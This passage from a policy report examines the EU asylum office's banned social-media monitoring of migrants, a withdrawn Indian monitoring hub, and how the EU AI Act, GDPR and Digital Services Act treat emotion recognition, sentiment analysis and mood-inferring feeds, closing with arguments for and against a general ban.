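The monitoring could harm vulnerable people. Many of them used social media to keep in touch with their families or share information that would help others travel, while the reports helped governments control that travel. Fear of monitoring could make people less willing to share advice or speak freely. EASO argued that users could expect to be monitored because EU leaders had made statements about combating abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski replied that it was unclear how those statements would have reached people who mostly came from outside the EU.

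The office defended the monitoring by saying that its reports had helped to detect migrants on their way to Europe, according to Statewatch's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*. If so, the monitoring had some benefit, but authorities might have detected the same people by other means. Detecting migrants is more obviously a border agency's job than an asylum office's.

The Indian plan would have raised a different problem, because "nationalistic feelings" are much less clearly a legitimate reason to monitor anyone than, for example, the need to correct false claims about a public service. Following named accounts also seems unnecessary for predicting how the public will react to a headline.

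### Would totals have been enough?

EASO responded to privacy concerns mainly by saying that its finished reports contained no personal data. Analysts blurred identifying details in screenshots and deleted their browsing histories every week. But data protection law applies when someone reads a named person's post, even if no report reproduces it. The blurring was also unreliable, since a sample report EASO gave the regulator contained email addresses and a phone number.

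A report that names no one can still harm the people it describes. Suppose analysts write that Tigrinya speakers increasingly recommend a particular border crossing. Police might then stop everyone there who looks Eritrean, including people who have never posted anything. Wiewiórowski called this risk "group discrimination", and giving each user control over their own data would not remove it.

Totals could still have served some of the office's aims. For example, to warn governments that a false rumour about asylum rules was spreading, it needed to know what the rumour was, which language it was in and roughly how far it had spread. The office could have paid an outside research group to supply only that information, although whoever read the posts would still have had to do so lawfully.

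In India, limiting the hub to totals would have addressed much of Moitra's complaint about profiling, because totals are not enough to build profiles. The ministry could still have followed trends and carried out much of the persuasion it had in mind. A government can test which slogan makes people feel more nationalistic by looking at average reactions, without knowing who anyone is.

### Who could bring the challenge

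Indian courts accept public interest litigation, in which a person can sue on behalf of the public. Moitra could therefore sue before the ministry had chosen a company. She did not have to show that the government had monitored her, which would have been impossible because the hub did not yet exist.

In the EU, the challenge began with EASO's own data protection officer, who asked the regulator for advice. The regulator had the power to turn that advice into an order. The people whose posts the analysts read played no part. They had a right to object but could hardly use it, because EASO had not published a notice about the monitoring on its website. Such a system protects people who don't know they are being watched, but it depends on someone inside the institution raising the issue. EASO's monitoring had been running for at least a year before anyone there raised it.

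### How durable the results were

India's withdrawal sets no precedent. Another ministry could publish a similar tender, and a new petitioner would have to argue the case from the beginning. The petitioner could cite the 2017 privacy judgment, but the remark about a surveillance state is not binding.

The EU ban has lasted longer than the word "temporary" suggests. The European Parliament (2021) welcomed the asylum office's decision to halt its monitoring "indefinitely". Parliament said the monitoring breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although the ban was based on a parallel law for EU institutions.

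Wiewiórowski had suggested that lawmakers could make such monitoring lawful by adding "publically available sources", along with safeguards, to the law for the office's successor. They did not add those words to the relevant article. The 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the new European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) to base its analysis on information from governments, EU bodies and the UN refugee agency "in particular". That phrase could allow other sources, but Wiewiórowski had interpreted the phrase in the draft as covering only comparable organisations.

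There is no public sign that the EUAA has resumed the monitoring. The register in the EUAA's *Privacy Statement* (2022), which includes notices from as recently as June 2026, still lists the reports as banned and lists no replacement. This does not rule out new monitoring, since EASO monitored social media for more than a year without notifying anyone.

The agency does use contractors to measure the reach of its own publicity. According to its *Record on the use of social media platforms* (2024), this can involve users' comments, ages and connections, but the agency stores only totals. It also hosts a forum where national officials exchange methods for using open sources in asylum work and explore sharing tools (EUAA, 2024).

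The ban does not apply to those officials, because the EDPS supervises only EU bodies. A national asylum authority or police force that wants to search the same Facebook groups answers to its own country's regulator and needs a legal basis under the laws that apply to it. The 28 countries that used to receive EASO's reports could each do the monitoring themselves if their laws allowed it.

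## What the EU's AI Act covers and leaves out

The EU asylum office had to stop its monitoring because of data protection law. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has since set rules specifically for AI. The Act's emotion rules cover software that infers emotions from faces, voices and bodies, but not software that infers them from what people write.

### The definition of emotion recognition

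The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give facial expressions, gestures, tone of voice, heartbeat and eye movements as examples. The definition covers software that infers emotion from how someone types, but not software that infers it from written text.

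The definition also leaves out physical states, such as pain and tiredness, and the mere detection of an obvious expression. Software that detects a smile meets the definition only if it uses the smile to infer that the person is happy.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Santalu's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* discusses ambiguities in the Act's definition of such a system, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the definition's scope "not entirely straightforward".

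### Bans, duties and exclusions

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, where people can't easily refuse it. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. For example, an employer could monitor stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals but not screen office staff for burnout.

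Everywhere else, emotion recognition is "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would put smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate in this category, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, even if the software analyses a recording later. They don't have to explain why they are using it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidelines on this duty, suggests notifying people with a pop-up before a game or a sign beside a camera. Neither notice would reach someone whose public video a company had downloaded.

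A separate ban covers AI that manipulates people, whether or not it uses biometric data. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

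The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine for a company (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
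| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

A developer that puts a system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the system is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The same regulation added bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, but did not change the emotion rules.

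The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use software that would be high-risk, and subject to the Act, if the police used it to investigate crime. The Act also covers foreign companies and agencies when the output of their software is used in the EU. It would not seem to cover an American or Chinese agency that analysed Europeans' videos only for its own use at home.

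### Six systems tested against the rules

Suppose the closed factory is in an EU country and the laid-off worker posts the same clip there. The table shows how the Act would probably treat six systems that might process the clip or the reactions to it.

| System | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Most relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Police tool that reads her face | Yes | High-risk requirements |
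| Police tool that reads her voice | Yes, if it uses her tone | High-risk requirements |
| Police tool that scores her captions | No | Rules on police profiling |
| Mood index from comments | No | Data protection law |
| Model that predicts what viewers will feel | Probably not | Depends on how someone uses it |
| Feed that infers a user's mood from watch time | Unclear | Manipulation ban, Digital Services Act |

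The workplace ban doesn't apply to police analysis of the worker's face, because the police are not her employer. They probably wouldn't have to inform her either, because that duty exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

Two other bans could limit what the police do with the result. The first forbids AI that uses biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion. It has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including in law enforcement, and lawyers could disagree about how much police work that exception allows. The second forbids using only a profile or a personality assessment to predict that someone will commit a crime. It covers only crimes, so it would not stop the police from predicting that the worker will join a lawful protest.

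The tone and pitch of the worker's voice are biometric but her words are not, so a tool that transcribes her speech and analyses only the transcript is doing text analysis. Many current models process the sound directly, and a developer might struggle to show that such a model did not use her tone.

The Act's emotion rules do not cover a police tool that scores captions. The tool could still be high-risk, because the Act lists as high-risk AI that profiles people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes.

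The same gap affects workplaces. Under the Commission's interpretation, an employer could run sentiment analysis on staff messages without breaking the ban on emotion recognition. But the text of the ban refers only to AI systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limited the ban to biometric data to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition, and a court could reject that limit. The Commission also says the Act's bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, which supports its interpretation.

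A mood index built from written comments uses no biometric data. One built from faces in videos would be harder to classify. The Commission says that software measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer any particular person's emotions, but that software checking for many angry faces may. An index that scored each face before adding up the results would probably count as emotion recognition, even if it then deleted the individual scores.

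**Viewers' feelings.** AV-CANet, the model trained on the eMotions dataset, predicts the emotion that a clip evokes in viewers. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring people's emotions from "their" biometric data, and the viewers supply none. But an official might treat the label as evidence of how the worker in the clip felt, and so infer her emotions partly from her face and voice. Under the Act, a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. Lawyers could argue over whether misreading a label changes the system's purpose.

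**Watch time.** The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and the Commission counts keystrokes and eye movements among them. Swiping is similar to typing, so software that inferred mood from the speed or pressure of swipes might well be using biometric data. Watch time reflects what a user chose to watch more than how they move, so it is probably not biometric, although a court could take a broader view.

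If watch time is not biometric, the emotion rules do not require the platform to tell users that it is guessing their mood. The manipulation ban would still apply, but it would be hard to use. The Commission thinks a music service may infer users' moods and recommend matching songs, as long as it doesn't expose them to too many depressing ones. It considers a service manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. A feed that keeps a sad teenager watching sad videos could be closer to either example, depending on how it affects the teenager.

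Significant harm would be difficult to prove, because the feed experiments on Facebook and X found only small effects on emotion and no sign that they lasted. The Commission says that brief, reversible effects may be less significant, but that the number of people affected and their vulnerability also matter. It focuses on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A feed that slightly shifted the political views of millions of people might not harm any of them in these ways.

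### Sensitive data and political opinions

A system that is lawful under the AI Act may still be illegal under data protection law. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers captions and comments as well as faces if they relate to an identifiable person. A separate law covers police use of personal data.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, health and certain other sensitive facts. An organisation needs a specific justification to use such data, such as the person's explicit consent. Emotions are not listed as sensitive, but the label "angry at the governing party" reveals a political opinion, and "depressed" may reveal something about health. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that information can count as sensitive even when it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. An agency that labels people's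 stance therefore faces stricter rules than one that labels only their tone.

The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This might cover the worker's opinion if she writes that the government should resign, but it is much less likely to cover an opinion that software deduces from her likes and viewing habits. In 2024 the Court ruled that a public statement by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising. The police face a different test and may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

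The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act has no such requirement, so software that reads a person's frown but cannot identify them may be using biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

EU rules on political advertising also forbid using sensitive personal data to profile people for targeted online adverts. A campaign can use other personal data to target these adverts only if it collected the data from the person and has their explicit consent. The rules apply only to advertising, so they would not stop a platform from favouring ordinary videos that make its users angry.

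### Large platforms and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is better suited to regulating feeds, because it doesn't depend on biometric data or on harm to a particular person. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must examine how their recommenders contribute to these risks, take steps to reduce the risks and undergo independent audits. They must also offer users a feed that is not based on profiling.

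A platform that infers mood from watch time could therefore have to consider whether its feed is making political debate angrier. But the platform writes the first assessment itself and may define the risk in a way that suits its interests. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 changes, these assessments are also the starting point for examining AI built into large platforms under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against the platforms.

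Outside researchers can help check the assessments. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from large platforms to study these risks. They could ask for users' watch times, for example.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has begun to enforce the Digital Services Act. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into how TikTok handled election risks, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Neither case was about inferring emotions.

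No authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act's bans on manipulation or emotion recognition. Slow preparation may be one reason. EU countries had to choose their enforcement authorities by August 2025, and the July 2026 changes mention delays in setting them up.

Starting a case under the AI Act is easier than challenging surveillance in a US court. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority without having to show that the system affected them personally. But each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a police force that broke the rules might have to stop using its software but pay no fine.

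### Should all emotion recognition be illegal?

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, and European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called for a general ban on emotion recognition. Part of the reasoning comes from a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. He proposed that freedom of thought includes the right not to disclose one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them improperly altered.

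The argument for a ban has four steps:

1. Freedom of thought is absolute, so no government interest can justify forcing people to reveal their inner lives or punishing them for what they think.
2. Emotion recognition reveals part of a person's inner life without their permission, or claims to.
3. If the software is accurate, it violates mental privacy. If it is inaccurate, people may suffer for feelings they never had.
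4. Safeguards are not enough, because people often can't refuse and an agency can reuse a system built for a harmless purpose.

Many people would accept the first step, but the second is debatable. People constantly infer one another's feelings from faces and voices, and someone who posts a video has chosen to show both. Supporters of a ban can reply that software makes it possible to do this to millions of people and search years of their videos, which no acquaintance could do.

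The third step is persuasive when officials use a label to make a decision about someone, especially given the scientific doubts about reading emotions from faces. It is less persuasive when nothing happens to the individual, as when a researcher publishes only national totals. The weakness that the fourth step describes in the duty to inform people is real, because a notice that doesn't state the purpose can't alert anyone when the purpose changes.

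One argument for regulating particular uses is that a general ban would harm some people. The Commission mentions software that helps people with autism or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. Other systems analyse the voices of emergency callers. A ban with exceptions for all of these would be similar to regulating by use, except that developers would have to justify each new exception.

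A ban limited to biometric data would also not cover text analysis. The police could still score the worker's captions and put her on a list of angry residents, even though they could no longer score her face. A narrower ban on use could forbid public authorities to link inferred emotions to identifiable people because of what they post. It would cover her face, voice and captions without affecting a blind person's phone. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to allow an exception for finding users who seem suicidal, and how to stop the police from using that exception for anything else.
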